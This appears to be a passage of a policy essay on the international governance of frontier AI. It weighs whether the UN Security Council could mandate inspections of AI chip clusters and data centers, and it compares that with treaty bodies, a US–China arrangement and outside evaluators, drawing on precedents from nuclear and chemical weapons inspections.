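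| Russia | Each state should decide its own controls, and international talks should proceed by consensus among governments |
| United States | Governments should build their own expertise and share best practices, without a global regulator |

The United States refused most explicitly. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control," repeating what Trump had told the General Assembly the day before, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* quotes him as also telling the Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand." The inspectors who went to Iraq in 1991 also knew little about its biological program, and they learned about it by inspecting.

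Russia's position would rule out an imposed inspectorate almost as firmly, because inspectors would be checking controls that Russia wants each state to set for itself. China sounded more favorable to international rules, but nothing in these reports suggests it offered to open its data centers.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the suggestion closest to inspections. He proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess the most advanced models and check one another's commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for common standards and fast incident reporting. Clément Delangue of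 Hugging Face suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their AI agents had done. Such records would help inspectors, but none of the proposals described a body with the right to enter a site.

Latvia convened another debate on 24 November, mainly about technology in war. Guterres asked for common methods to "evaluate and verify risks" and for "credible and independent oversight," according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reports that he compared this with the oversight that had earned public trust in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. Nuclear oversight includes international inspectors, but national regulators do most of the oversight of medicines, so the comparison doesn't show whether he wanted international or national oversight of AI.

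The Council might be more likely to adopt a resolution modeled on 1540 than to create an inspectorate. The resolution could require every state to outlaw terrorists' use of AI to develop biological weapons. National authorities would enforce the ban, which fits what Russia and the United States said they wanted, but nobody outside a country would have the right to check compliance.

### A small state that hosts a foreign company's cluster

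Suppose a small state provides land and electricity for 32,000 AI chips that belong to a foreign company. The Council's vote would depend mostly on the company's nationality. If the company were Chinese, the United States might propose inspections and China could veto them. If it were American, the roles would be reversed. The Council could approve inspections if the company came from a country without a veto, or if its home government had lost control of it and wanted help.

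Evidence could come from the chip maker's sales records, the exporting government's license files and the host's electricity meters. The host does not own the cluster, so it might cooperate willingly but know very little about what the chips were computing.

The exporting government might not need the Council. It could make inspections a condition of the chip sale and stop further deliveries if the company refused. The host state could also cut off the electricity within minutes. Neither measure would recover model weights that the company had already sent abroad. Sanctions on the host alone would punish a government that controlled neither the weights nor the company's records. A Council mandate would therefore also have to bind the company's home state, so that inspectors could follow the weights and records there.

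### A middle power with its own program

A resolution to inspect a middle power would need votes from at least four of the ten elected members even if all five permanent members supported it, so seven elected members could block it by abstaining. Many elected members might sympathize with the objections India raised at the November debate. Its ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, said that the use of new technology in conflicts must respect sovereignty, raised the problem of "technology denial", and warned that technological change must not deepen existing inequalities, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026).

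The Council has acted against the weapons programs of states without a veto. In 2006 it imposed sanctions over the nuclear programs of North Korea and Iran, in unanimous votes that included China and Russia. All five permanent members had an interest in keeping the number of nuclear powers small. They might also want to stop a dangerous AI program, but a model that hospitals and banks also run on would be much harder to condemn than a nuclear test.

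Much of the evidence against a state would come from national intelligence agencies, and the countries with the best agencies also have AI companies that compete with that state's. After the intelligence errors on Iraq in 2003, other Council members would have good reason to ask for evidence they could check themselves, such as import records or staff testimony.

If the state refused inspections, the Council could ban chip sales to it, which would slow the AI program's growth but not stop the program. If 5% of a stock of 32,000 chips failed each year, about 27,400 would still work after three years. Military action would be possible but dangerous, and bombing would leave inspectors with less to examine. An AI program that already had its chips could be as hard to stop as the nuclear program of North Korea, which expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009 and went on building nuclear weapons under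 sanctions.

### A permanent member

An unwilling permanent member would veto inspections, but nine members could still put an allegation on the agenda, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. The accused government would then face pressure to answer in public. France and the United Kingdom would have the same protection from inspections as the United States and China, despite their much smaller AI industries.

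The evidence would come from rival states' intelligence agencies, employees who spoke out, and the company's own records if its government let it release them. A foreign agency might have to reveal a valuable source to prove its case, and it would have little reason to do so when the Council could not act on the evidence.

If a permanent member refused inspection, other governments could only apply pressure of their own. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make equipment or parts that the American or Chinese chip industry needs, but withholding them would hurt their own companies and invite retaliation. A permanent member would open its data centers only if it got something in return, most plausibly access to its rival's.

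### Inspectorates that would not need the Council

Three alternatives rely on consent:

| Option | Who must agree | Status in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty body like the IAEA or OPCW | Every state that joins | Proposals only | States can stay out or withdraw |
| US–China agreement with mutual inspection | Two governments | An agreement on AI incidents, without inspections | Data centers in other countries |
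| Outside evaluators inside AI companies | Each company | Commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI | Companies that refuse, and secret sites |

A treaty body could apply the same rules to the United States and China as to other states. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this, but it took more than a decade to negotiate and another four years to enter into force. An AI treaty could start with a few members, as the MIRI draft proposes.

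The two governments could move faster without the Council. At their summit in September 2026, they made what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal on AI incidents. Under such a deal, each government still decides what to tell the other, whereas inspectors could look for themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other of nuclear accidents, but did not open their missile sites to each other's inspectors until a 1987 treaty.

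Outside evaluators are the furthest along. In September 2026 Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month six American companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, but it has no legal force.

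Evaluators inside a company might see plans and test results that no foreign inspector would be allowed to see. But their access depends on the company's consent, and they have no right to search for chips it has not disclosed. China would also have little reason to trust evaluators chosen by American companies. These evaluators could still give a future inspectorate tested procedures and people who know how to use them.

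Mutual inspection by the United States and China would do the most to reduce the danger, because it would cover the companies that train most of the largest models. But it would require the two governments to trust each other with their most valuable secrets. Neither government had publicly proposed it by the end of November.

### Inspecting only the weak

The Council's composition is a problem even when no permanent member would use its veto. The Stimson Center notes that the Council's permanent membership still reflects the balance of power in 1945. A Council mandate for AI inspections would let the five permanent members impose rules on other states that they could refuse for themselves.

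Nuclear inspections are already unequal in this way. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires most members to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, but it exempts the five nuclear powers it recognizes. These are also the Council's five permanent members, though each has voluntarily opened some civilian sites to inspection. The treaty's other members accepted this in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. India refused to join because it considered the treaty discriminatory, and it built nuclear weapons. India could reject an unequal AI regime for the same reason.

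Supporters of unequal inspections could reply that a dangerous model is dangerous wherever someone trains it, and that catching some prohibited runs is better than catching none. This is a fair argument for inspecting a state that has already attacked others with AI. It is a much weaker argument for a general policy, because inspectors would search the countries with the fewest chips while the largest training runs continued in the United States and China.

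A Council mandate would be easier to defend if those two countries had already accepted inspections by treaty. The Council could then support the treaty body with powers that no treaty can create. It could require states outside the treaty to admit the inspectors, forbid a state under investigation to withdraw from the treaty, and order every country to stop selling chips to any state that refused.

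Syria provides a precedent. In September 2013, under threat of American air strikes, it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Council then unanimously required it to cooperate with the OPCW, whose inspectors verified the removal and destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. The OPCW later found that Syria's declaration had been incomplete, and by then Russia was using its veto to protect Syria.

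If the United States or China broke an AI treaty, it could likewise veto any punishment by the Council. The other country would then respond mainly by closing its own data centers to inspectors and resuming whatever training the treaty had banned.
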